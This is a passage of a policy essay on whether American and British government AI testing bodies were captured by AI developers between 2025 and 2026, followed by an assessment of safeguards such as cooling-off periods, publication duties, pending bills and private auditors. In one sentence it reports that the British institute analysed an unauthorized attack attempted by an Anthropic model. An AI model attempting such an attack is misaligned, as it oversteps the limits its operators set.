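| June 2026 | US | Executive order gives other agencies a classified testing role; center has to stop publishing model reports | President, White House officials |
| July 2026 | US | Fall resigns | Fall |
| July 2026 | Britain | Institute moves to the Cabinet Office | New prime minister |
| Autumn 2026 | US | CAISI becomes CAISSI | Trump administration |
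| October–November 2026 | US | Officials plan to move senior staff to the White House; center starts reporting there informally | White House |

The American institute came close to losing much of its staff before it was renamed. In February 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) relayed reports that the administration would dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The likely targets were people still on probation, including most of the young institute's staff. Axios (2025) reported that NIST ultimately lost 73 people, about 2 percent of its staff. Of these, 42 worked in the offices that handle subsidies for chip factories, and none was a technical employee.

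Elon Musk led the cost-cutting team behind such dismissals and owned xAI, a developer that had not signed up to help the institute with its standards. This is the closest example in the 2025 record of a developer acting against the institute. But his team was dismissing probationary workers across the government, and a campaign against the institute would hardly have spared its technical staff.

That same month, NIST's new written instructions to the institute's research partners linked the reduction of bias to "human flourishing and economic competitiveness," according to *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a Wired article reposted by EMEA Tribune. The instructions also dropped work on labeling AI-generated content and tracing its origin.

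The name seems to have been less settled. On May 29, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft announcement that kept "safety" in the title and left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a name without the word. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards," although the institute had never issued a binding standard.

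Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favors AI safeguards, instead welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name." Both were partly right. The center went on testing models for help with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but Lutnick also told it to oppose burdensome foreign regulation and secure American "dominance" of international standards, neither of which protects anyone from a dangerous model.

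The center's third name, from autumn 2026, is much less informative. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported that President Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence." The center would therefore have had to change its name whatever anyone thought of its work.

### Whether developers wanted these orders

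Lutnick's statement made the center the industry's main contact in government and kept companies' agreements with it voluntary. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that he said of AI, "we're not going to regulate it," at an awards ceremony around that time. The industry stood to gain from at least part of the change, so the causal claim passes one hoop test.

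The capture explanation does badly on another test. If developers brought about the reorientation through the center, there should be some sign that they asked for it or that the center's staff proposed it, but no such request or proposal has become public. Lutnick said he was acting under the president's direction, and political leaders had announced that direction months before the center was renamed. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety soon after taking office. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance called for less AI regulation at a summit in Paris, and the administration did not bring the institute to it.

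The June 2026 order to stop publishing is even harder to attribute to developers. Gizmodo, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had called for a stronger center only a week before news of the order broke. OpenAI may have had selfish reasons, since a draft House bill would authorize $100 million for the center and also override some state AI laws. A company might accept a better-funded federal tester in exchange for fewer state rules. But that would give OpenAI a reason to want a stronger center, and the administration's order weakened it.

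The order also stopped publications that helped American companies. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd praised the center for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones and for exposing security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An American developer that controlled the center would have wanted more reports like these.

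A contest between government agencies better explains the order to stop publishing. The president's executive order of June 2 had told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. It let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, some officials believed this gave a new group work the center was already doing. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among those who told the center to stop publishing. He and his allies had won control of the subject, and they may also have worried that publishing would tell criminals which models were good at hacking.

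None of this shows that the industry lacked influence in Washington. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's AI adviser until early 2026. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that after he left for an advisory council, Ryan Baasch, a deputy at the National Economic Council, was said to be continuing his work. Transformer reported that Sacks and several business leaders were among those who fought over the decision to block Anthropic's models. The center had little influence on that decision.

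An industry with that much access to the president does not need to capture a thirty-person laboratory that hardly anyone consults. Developers may well have shaped the administration's general approach to AI. If so, they did it through that access rather than through the center, and the center's hiring practices cannot be the reason for its new purpose.

### The removal of Collin Burns

It should be easy to appoint people from the industry to a captured center. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Burns, who had worked at Anthropic since December 2024, but he lost the post within days.

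Accounts of what happened differ. Hansen, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, relayed a Washington Post story that Burns had to resign as director after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a legal battle with the administration over its refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Commerce Department told Mitchell only that it had decided to move in a different direction, and thanked Burns for his willingness to serve.

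It is unclear whether Burns kept another job at the center. Mitchell's article originally said that he would leave, but a correction withdrew this without saying that he would stay. Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, wrote that Burns was dismissed from his position, which may mean just the directorship.

Goldman also reported a second reason for his removal. Unnamed officials said nobody had told them about the appointment. Officials may object to anyone another department appoints to an important job without asking them, wherever that person used to work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) gives this explanation some support. It cited a report in The Information that in about April 2026 Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Cairncross and the science adviser Michael Kratsios, to manage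 the center jointly with him. A White House official later said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had prompted the plan to move the center's leaders closer to the White House.

Both reasons could have contributed, and they would have reinforced each other. If the Post's account is right, it is close to conclusive evidence that ties to a developer provoked hostility. But the hostility was toward one company. Paul Christiano, who came from OpenAI, kept his senior post, and the administration was about to sign agreements with three other developers.

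The dates also limit how much hostility toward Anthropic can explain. Lutnick renamed the center in June 2025, but the Pentagon dispute became public only in 2026. An older grievance is possible. Goldman suggests that Anthropic's hiring of former Biden officials may have soured relations, and one of them, Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined in March 2025, before the renaming. Still, nothing in Lutnick's statement points to Anthropic, and the administration's dislike of AI regulation was a much more obvious motive.

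Fall, who replaced Burns, had held government science posts and is not reported to have worked for a developer. He resigned after three months, and the department gave no reason, according to Quartz (2026). A Commerce official told Axios (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, though the department's April statement had praised his scientific leadership without mentioning this. The department expected to name a successor within weeks but had not done so by November. Hostility toward Anthropic may explain why the center lost Burns, but not why it lost Fall, who had no ties to the company.

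### Why the center was easy to redirect

Lutnick was able to change the center's name and tasks with a press statement because Congress had never written those tasks into law. Transformer argues that a statute would protect the center from political influence. One House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the center's current work into law and raise its funding to $20 million.

The claim that dependence on developers lowered resistance is most convincing here. The Biden administration had built the American institute on voluntary agreements with companies. This let the institute begin testing quickly, without waiting for Congress, and the companies avoided any legal duty. But because the institute could operate without a statute, nobody had to pass one while its supporters were in power.

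Laws protect an agency's duties better than its employees. The chip subsidy offices carry out a law that Congress passed in 2022, and they still lost more people in March 2025 than the rest of NIST combined. A law requiring the center to publish its findings might have made the June 2026 order illegal, but it could not have kept Burns or Fall in the job.

Developers were probably not to blame for the missing statute either. Congress passes few technology laws of any kind. When House members tried to authorize more money for the center in June 2026, Transformer reports, a procedural rule that caps such increases stopped them. More importantly, hiring was not a factor. Lutnick could have issued the same statement even if every member of staff had come from a university.

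The center's work was also easy to relabel. NIST announced the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as research on safety risks, and Kelly said at the time that safety was "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation." Under Trump, the center described its work with the same two companies in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*. A test of whether a model can help someone attack a computer network fits either description. An audit of hiring software would have been harder to call a matter of national security.

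However, an agenda that was hard to relabel would have been no safer, since the administration deleted fairness from the instructions to research partners. Work that it could call security did much better. In 2026 NIST restarted the chemical and biological security group in its consortium, the outside organizations that had advised the institute on measurement. Relabeling may have preserved tests that the government would otherwise have cut.

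Few outsiders had much reason to fight for the center's old purpose. Several nonprofits had protested when it seemed about to lose its staff, but they often defended it in the administration's terms. The head of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Meyer that eliminating the institute "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive." Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the cuts "a gift to China" and said NIST was responsible for maintaining American leadership in AI. Lutnick gave the center much the same purpose in June, and Carson's organization welcomed the news.

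This may have been good tactics. The institute survived, and an appeal to fairness would not have impressed Musk. But the nonprofits had defended the institute's existence, which left them little ground for objecting to a new mission. They were addressing a government that cared about China, and there is no sign that they got these arguments from developers.

The consortium might have been another source of resistance. FedScoop reported that it had grown from about 200 members to about 280, but that outsiders could not tell what it had been doing. NIST relaunched it in May 2026 with a new name and an emphasis on AI innovation and adoption. The National (2026) quoted the agency as saying that "reorienting the consortium" would help carry out the president's AI action plan. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes, so each organization could agree or leave, but they had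 no collective vote.

The public had even less reason to complain, because the center had published detailed results on so few models that hardly anyone outside the field depended on them. ABC News contrasts AI testing with car safety, where the government crash-tests vehicles and publishes the results. Millions of car buyers would notice if those ratings disappeared.

By mid-2026 the center had allies. Budd wrote his letter in June, members of Congress asked in August why the reports had stopped, and OpenAI wanted more funding for the center. This support had no visible effect, and in November the center was still not publishing its model reports. If a senator from the president's party and the country's best-known AI company could not reverse the order, a few more allies would probably not have helped, and only a legal duty to publish might have.

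### Washington's return to testing

The American government began to do more testing in spring 2026. The May agreements extended pre-release testing to three more developers. Axios called this a sharp change from an approach that had put rapid innovation first.

Anthropic's Mythos was the main reason. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what a model so good at hacking could do to the financial system, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to his concerns. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said on television that future models should go through a process that proves them safe, "just like an FDA drug." That was a stronger commitment than any the Biden administration had made.

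The executive order that followed was much weaker. It created a voluntary framework for giving the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release, whereas an earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90 days. By September, Lutnick was telling Axios that the government would not take a heavier hand with AI (*Lutnick's G20 summit flex*, 2026). "No, the opposite," he said, and he called the June controls on Anthropic's models a one-off.

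The cut from 90 days to 30 is probably the best place to look for industry influence, because a shorter delay is worth a lot of money to a company racing its competitors. Developers may well have lobbied for it. But they would have lobbied the officials drafting the order, and there is no indication that the center had any say.

The return to testing also counts against capture as the cause. Between early 2025 and mid-2026 the center had the same kind of staff, relied on the same kind of voluntary access and had roughly the same budget, so none of these could explain why the government turned away from safety testing and then partly back toward it. The priorities of the president's advisers did change, first with the election and then with Mythos.

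A political explanation can easily become too convenient, since one can attribute any government decision to whoever signed it. This one would be weaker if the center had adopted the new purpose before its superiors told it to, or if its staff had lobbied for the change while ministers or White House officials hesitated, but no evidence of either has come to light.

The center did not become more independent as it ran more evaluations. During this period, the administration removed a page about the new agreements from the Commerce Department's website without explanation, ordered the center to stop publishing, and launched a cybersecurity initiative called Gold Eagle without it, as NDTV reported. In October, according to Reuters, the White House planned to bring in three of the center's senior officials to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for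 AI, had warned in May that evaluations could become "another political tool."

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. No example has become public, and supporters of the arrangement hope it will bring the center more influence and money. Although White House control did not result from capture, it could lead to it, because a company that wants a milder report would now know whom to lobby.

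The arrangement may not last. In November, *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Cairncross had lost his job and that the Pentagon's chief information officer would replace him. Cairncross was one of the two officials who were supposed to take charge of the center, which still exists.

### Britain's change of name

No election could explain when Britain dropped part of its AI Security Institute's earlier agenda of broad safety work. Labour had been in power for seven months when it renamed the institute in February 2025, and the same technology secretary had been in charge throughout. Alongside the new name, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic aimed at using AI in public services.

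That coincidence looks suspicious because ministers were negotiating with a developer while they were deciding what the institute was for. The claim that developers caused the change therefore passes a hoop test it could have failed. But a government that wants economic growth will be negotiating with some technology company in most months. The partnership would be much stronger evidence if Anthropic had asked for the new name, or if ministers had offered it as part of the deal.

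Anthropic had no obvious reason to ask for the change. It markets itself as the safety-minded developer, and a government laboratory with "safety" in its name helped make AI safety respectable. Nor did the change bring Anthropic gentler treatment. Some of the most detailed findings that the British institute later published were about Anthropic's models, including an analysis of an unauthorized attack that one of them attempted.

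Events abroad are a more plausible influence. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration at the Paris summit earlier that month, and Meyer notes that Britain renamed its institute days later. Ministers may have wanted to please an American administration that disliked talk of AI safety, or they may have reached similar conclusions on their own. Nobody has published a British memo from before the American election that proposed the new name, but such a memo would nearly rule out pressure from Trump's administration.

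The comparison with the United States is informative because the two bodies started out so alike.

| | British institute | American center |
|---|---|---|
| Change of government shortly before the new name | No | Yes |
| Former developer employees in senior technical posts | Yes | Yes |
| Legal right to test models | No | No |
| Funding | Another £120 million announced | Still $10 million a year from Congress, plus a loan |
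| Reports on named models in 2026 | More common | Halted by order in June |
| Permanent head in November 2026 | Yes | No |

Both bodies hired from developers and tested their models only with permission, so neither practice can explain why only one lost its freedom to publish. The most important difference is what their governments wanted. British ministers kept funding the institute and let it publish embarrassing results, while the White House took control of the American center. With only two cases, other differences could also matter. The British institute is several times larger and works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, so ministers have more to lose by silencing it.

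The British case provides hardly any evidence about whether an institute can resist redirection, because no British government has tried to stop the institute's work. Burnham's government moved it to the Cabinet Office in 2026, and a less friendly prime minister could use the same powers to shrink it or keep its results private. The White House exposed the institute's weakness that September, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from the British testers. Britain had no legal right to the models and could only appeal to the companies' goodwill.

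### The explanation that survives in each country

In the United States, politics explains the center's new purpose, the end of publication and the move toward the White House. Political leaders had announced their views beforehand, gave the orders, and partly reversed course when Mythos frightened them. Hostility toward Anthropic probably explains some of Burns's removal. The claim that capture of the center caused the reorientation fails, although industry influence on the White House remains a real possibility.

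The claim about weak resistance holds only in part. The center was easier to redirect because it had a voluntary basis, with no law defining its mission or protecting its right to publish. It is much harder to argue that the former company employees on its staff made any difference, because politicians could rename the center with a press statement and did not need its staff to agree.

Politics is also the best explanation for the change in Britain, though there the same government changed its priorities, perhaps partly to stay close to Washington. The change was also much smaller than in America. Ministers dropped bias and freedom of speech from the institute's remit, but it went on studying loss of control and testing more models. There is no evidence that capture caused the change, there was no sign of hostility toward people from developers, and nobody has yet tested the institute's ability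 to resist.

Several records could change these judgments. For the American renaming, the most useful would be the drafts from the last week of May 2025, with the names of the people who removed "safety" and added the line about foreign regulation. Logs of Lutnick's meetings that spring would show which companies he had seen. A company's text in one of the drafts would be the direct evidence that the causal claim lacks.

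The order to stop publishing is not public either. Its wording would show whether the pause had an end date, whether it covered Chinese models, and what reason officials gave. The companies' comments on the 90-day draft would show whether they asked for the shorter period. Burns's personnel file would show whether he stayed, and perhaps whether anyone objected to Anthropic or only to the way Lutnick's department had hired him.

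There is least evidence about resistance inside the center. In 2024, unnamed sources claimed that NIST staff were threatening to resign over Christiano's appointment, but no similar report followed the renaming in 2025. Staff may have approved of the new name, kept their objections private or decided that keeping their jobs mattered more. Internal emails could show which of these happened, and comparing staff who had worked for developers with their colleagues would show whether industry ties had made anyone more willing to go along. The number of consortium members who refused to sign the 2026 amendment would be a rough measure of dissent outside the center.

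For Britain, the equivalent records are the advice that ministers received before February 2025 and the correspondence with Anthropic about the partnership. If officials had settled on the new name before the negotiations began, the timing of the two announcements would be very weak evidence of capture. If the name first appeared in the correspondence with Anthropic, capture would again be a serious explanation.

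## Safeguards and the evidence that they work

Most known defenses against capture come from agencies that make rules. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of their volume on capture, Moss and Carpenter list courts that can strike down an agency's decision, public comment on draft rules, cost-benefit review by a White House office, press scrutiny, consumer groups with an official role, and power divided among several regulators. They add independent experts and "devil's advocates" inside the agency. They think such defenses work better than most people assume, though they say research on prevention is at an early stage.

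Much of this list does not help an AI testing institute. A court can overturn a rule, but British and American test reports are not binding, so a court has nothing to overturn. The measures that could help mostly concern staff, money, access and publication.

### Cooling-off periods and recusal

A cooling-off period makes officials wait before they join or lobby for a company they dealt with. It is meant to block economic capture by making the future job worth less. In the patent study, examiners favored possible employers most when those employers were hiring, which suggests that delaying the reward would make it less tempting, though the study did not test a waiting period.

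American law mostly restricts what former officials do in a new job and seldom stops them from taking it. They can never represent a company before the government on a specific matter they personally worked on, such as a contract. Senior officials also cannot lobby their old agency for a year. These rules allow a move as quick as Elizabeth Kelly's from the American institute to Anthropic. Britain's Business Appointment Rules can go further, because they let the government make departing civil servants wait before starting a new job or forbid them to lobby.

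An AI tester whom a developer would pay $2 million (about £1.5 million) would lose that sum by waiting a year out of work, and many good candidates would refuse to join an institute on those terms. The British institute could pay ten leavers their old salary of £145,000 during the wait. This would cost £1.45 million, about 2 percent of its annual budget, but each leaver would still be more than £1.3 million worse off. Their knowledge would also go out of date quickly. A wait of a few months, only for people who negotiated with a developer or signed off on its tests, would put off fewer recruits but would also be a weaker deterrent.

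Recusal keeps officials out of decisions about a particular company. American ethics rules normally require it for a year when a decision involves an official's former employer, and also while an official is negotiating for a job with the company. Recusal weakens testing more when a body has few specialists. If a center has 20 testers, two from each of five developers and ten from elsewhere, recusal removes only two from any test. But if one of those two is the center's only biologist, the center cannot properly test that developer's model for biological risks.

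Recusal also does little about shared assumptions. A former OpenAI employee can stay out of every test of OpenAI's models and still help decide which risks the institute studies. Wei and colleagues recommend stronger conflict-of-interest reviews and AI training for government ethics offices. The training seems worthwhile because an ethics officer who does not understand model testing will struggle to see which decisions affect which company.

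### Higher pay

Better pay makes industry jobs less tempting but doesn't prevent staff from taking them. Raising the salaries of ten senior technical staff at the British institute from £145,000 to £300,000 each would cost £1.55 million a year, a little over 2 percent of its budget. The raise would probably keep some people who want to stay but have a mortgage to pay, though it would hardly affect someone choosing between £300,000 and £1.5 million.

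The evidence here is also indirect. American utility commissions with larger budgets and stricter recruitment were less susceptible to capture, but larger budgets can pay for many things besides salaries. Nolan McCarty, a political scientist whose work Moss and Carpenter summarize, recommends career paths that depend less on the regulated industry. For AI testers, this could mean senior research posts in government and easier moves to universities, so that they can advance without joining a developer.

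### A hiring ban or a mixed team

A ban on hiring from developers would keep out industry assumptions, but also much of the expertise an institute needs to question what developers tell it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another contributor to the volume, compared three American public health agencies with the firearms bureau, which was much less independent of the gun dealers it regulated. The health agencies had built up their own scientific expertise.

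A little statistics shows when a ban would backfire. The average squared error of an estimate is its bias squared plus its variance, which measures random scatter. Suppose a former developer employee underestimates a risk by 2 percentage points on average, with a scatter (standard deviation) of 2 points. An outsider has no bias but knows less, and so has a scatter of 4 points. Their average squared errors are

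former employee: 2² + 2² = 8

outsider: 0² + 4² = 16

The biased expert is more accurate in this invented case, so the ban doubles the error. Averaging the two people's estimates lowers the error further, to 6, because the bias falls to 1 and the variance to (4 + 16)/4 = 5. A ban would give a lower error than averaging only if the former employee's bias exceeded about 6.6 points.

The calculation assumes that the two people make unrelated mistakes. If both learned the field from the same small community, averaging helps less.

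Outsiders from universities may not be independent either. The economist Luigi Zingales warned in the same volume that an industry can capture a profession that regulators rely on. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend non-industry funding for research and access to computing power and data for academics.

### Professional identity and internal critics

Many of the experts Wei interviewed thought targeted remedies for cultural capture were largely intractable. The Dutch surveys give some reason to be less pessimistic, because attachment to the financial sector mattered much less among supervisors with a strong professional identity. Few remedies besides strengthening that identity have such direct support.

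An institute could strengthen this identity with training, a code of conduct and regular work with government testers in other countries. This would cost little and exclude no one. But the surveys compared people whose identities were already strong or weak, and did not test whether such programs work. People who care about public service may just be better at resisting industry influence. The institute would also need staff to identify with public testing in particular, since a general loyalty to "AI safety" includes colleagues at the companies.

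An internal critic could look for problems that other staff had missed. James Kwak proposed that agencies employ independent devil's advocates to argue for contrarian views. In an AI institute, the critic might argue that a test was too easy or that a summary understated the findings. Even two such posts would cost little, but the role could become a formality if the critic could not see the raw results or had no right to publish a dissent.

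The critic would also need protection from politicians. American departments have inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct from inside. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, reports that President Trump has removed more of them than all other presidents combined, in several cases because of critical reports or disclosures to Congress. An institute's critic who could be fired for an inconvenient memo would soon learn to avoid writing them.

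### Legal access and guaranteed publication

A legal right of access, which the European Commission already has, addresses both information capture and the fear of losing access to future models, but only if the testers can use it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a framework that would require the American center to test models before release. Under that framework, the center could not block a release, and a developer could release a model if the tests were not finished by a deadline.

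This limits the rule's effect to the models the center has the capacity to test. Suppose 20 testers provide 240 months of work a year and each evaluation takes ten months of work, so they can finish 24 a year. If five developers release 40 models that year, 16 reach the public without a finished test, even though the law nominally covers all 40. A developer could also try to avoid scrutiny by releasing a model when the center is busiest.

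A duty to publish would protect unwelcome findings from a nervous director, an angry developer and an embarrassed minister. Without a legal right of access, however, it might reduce the number of tests. Imagine a developer that gains 5 from a good result, loses 20 from a published bad one, and expects a bad result 30 percent of the time. If the institute always publishes, the developer's expected gain is

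0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 20 = −2.5

so it keeps the model to itself. If the institute publishes only half of its bad results, the expected gain is 3.5 − 3 = 0.5, and the developer agrees to the test. The two safeguards therefore work much better together. A legal right of access stops developers from avoiding a strict publisher, and the duty to publish stops the institute from burying what it finds.

Some details must stay secret, but a workable law could require the institute to disclose every test it ran, the main result and the reason for any omission. Someone outside the institute would have to check those reasons, because otherwise the institute could cite security to justify any omission. Such a duty would also let courts decide whether an order to stop publishing was lawful. But as Elizabeth Magill noted in the capture volume, judicial review happens only when someone with the legal right to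 sue does so.

### American bills

The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish the American center in law. The House science committee approved it unanimously on June 25, 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would authorize $20 million a year for 2027 through 2032, twice the 2026 appropriation. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

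Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew it, saying it was not yet possible to know how much the center needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. That cap could matter as much as the budget, because it could prevent the center from hiring people it needs even when it has the money to pay them.

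The bill also orders a study of whether the center should leave NIST. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have considered moving it out of the Commerce Department because that department's main mission is economic growth. Christopher Carrigan's research on the agency that oversaw American offshore drilling supports their concern. He found that voters and legislators had given the agency potentially incompatible aims, so its favoritism toward industry came partly from its design. But moving the center to the Department of War or the Department of Energy would strengthen the focus on security that already shapes its agenda.

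Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have also drafted a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It would give the center $100 million and have it license private organizations to audit frontier developers. Each developer would need a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported that the draft would also let federal law override state AI laws for three years. This could remove a useful check. In a study of the Department of Transportation, Susan Webb Yackee found that comments from state and local officials could counterbalance business interests.

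By July the override had left the broader bill with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, and there is no known floor vote on the narrower one. Bills that do not become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then have the majority. Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reported that Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, wants the new Congress to act. Some Democrats favor different tools. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft House bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Such lawsuits would give the public some protection even if every government tester were captured.

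### Who would choose and pay the evaluators

Several proposals rely on private evaluators, but auditors that want repeat business have long had a reason to please their clients. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) reports that respondents to a US government consultation raised this problem, and it favors more federal support for independent audits.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes the most direct solution, a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. If five auditors compete and the developer chooses, a lenient one might raise its chance of being hired again from 20 to 80 percent. If the clearinghouse assigns jobs at random, the chance stays at 20 percent however lenient the auditor is. Auditors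 could still be lenient in the hope of selling the developer other services, and developers that dislike the system need not join.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that companies pool their money in a fund run by an independent nonprofit. That weakens the link between one developer's payment and one evaluator's report. The industry would still help set the standards for evaluators, along with universities and nonprofits, so it could influence evaluators as a group even if no company could punish an individual evaluator.

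Developers have also proposed safeguards. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have each developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports. In November, Anthropic's chief executive set out principles for legislation, including outside testing and auditing, as well as evaluators embedded in the companies (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). His earlier plan called for these evaluators to have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some.

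Embedded evaluators could see far more than a government tester with a copy of the finished model. They would also spend their days with the people they were judging, which is very close to the conditions that Kwak associated with cultural capture. Rotating them every year would help, but they would leave just as they had learned how the company worked. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow. A self-interested company can still propose a good law, but Karpf's objection is a strong reason for someone other than the company to choose the evaluators.

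| Proposal | Who tests | Who chooses the tester | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | American center | Government | Taxpayers |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Licensed private auditors | Apparently the developer | Unclear |
| Federation of American Scientists | Accredited private auditors | Federal clearinghouse | Developers that opt in |
| Tech Policy Press | Qualified private assessors | Unclear | A pooled fund |
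| Anthropic's framework | Qualified independent evaluators | Developer | Unclear |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators, voluntary version | Evaluators inside the company | Apparently the developer | Unclear |

Britain has no comparable law in progress, so civil servants still choose the tests, taxpayers pay for them, and developers decide whether to hand over the models.

### The argument against a central regulator

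Dean Ball thinks a powerful public regulator would make capture worse. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), he argues that officials in ordinary contact with companies that know more than they do find it hard not to defer to them. Ball, who later worked in the Trump White House and then joined OpenAI, worries even more about other interest groups. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies stand to lose income to AI, and a single regulator would give them one place to lobby for rules that slow it down. He proposes that government authorize several competing private bodies. Developers could opt in to oversight by one of them in return for protection from some lawsuits.

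Competition among overseers can also lead to capture, because a developer that can choose its overseer may choose the most lenient one. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but the government would have to enforce them, and its officials would again need enough expertise to judge the companies' claims.

Moss and Carpenter answer the general argument with their distinction between weak and strong capture. If *B* is the benefit of a public body, *K* its cost, *C* the damage from capture and η the value of the best alternative, abolishing the body makes sense only when

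*B* − *K* − *C* < η

With invented values of 100 for *B*, 20 for *K* and 50 for η, capture could do up to 30 units of damage before the alternative became better. The value of η must also account for capture of the alternative. If competing private bodies would be worth 70 without industry influence but lose 30 to it, η is only 40, and the public body could lose up to 40 to capture before it was worth replacing.

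Dividing the work among several public bodies is a less drastic option. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued that this makes collusion harder, since a company has to win over more than one regulator. But McCarty's work suggests that it can backfire in complex fields by leaving each regulator with less expertise. Splitting the American center's thirty or so people among three agencies would probably make all three more dependent on developers.

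### Independence from companies and from politicians

Safeguards against companies often give more power to the government. If Congress gave the center a right to inspect any model, developers could no longer silence it by withholding access. But a president could use the same right to harass a company that had displeased him, and the administration's dispute with Anthropic makes that easy to imagine. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported in September that the vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. A body that answers to the White House would struggle to publish a result that damaged such a partnership.

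Funding involves the same trade-off. Public money means testers don't depend on developers for income, but it lets politicians cut the budget after an embarrassing report. A compulsory levy on developers, at a rate fixed by law, would protect testers from both kinds of pressure better than annual appropriations or voluntary gifts, though politicians could still change the law and the industry would lobby over the rate.

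The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for American agencies to remain independent and expert, which is partly why it prefers private auditors under federal oversight. But the clearinghouse it proposes would still be a federal body, and a president who controlled it could influence which auditors got accredited. Assigning auditors to companies at random would limit the damage, because officials could not pick a friendly auditor for a favored company or a hostile one for its rival.

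Even if a statute required the center to publish, the government would still choose its director. Parliament could place a similar duty on the British institute and require ministers to explain any result they withheld. A government with a large majority could repeal that duty, but it would have to do so in public.
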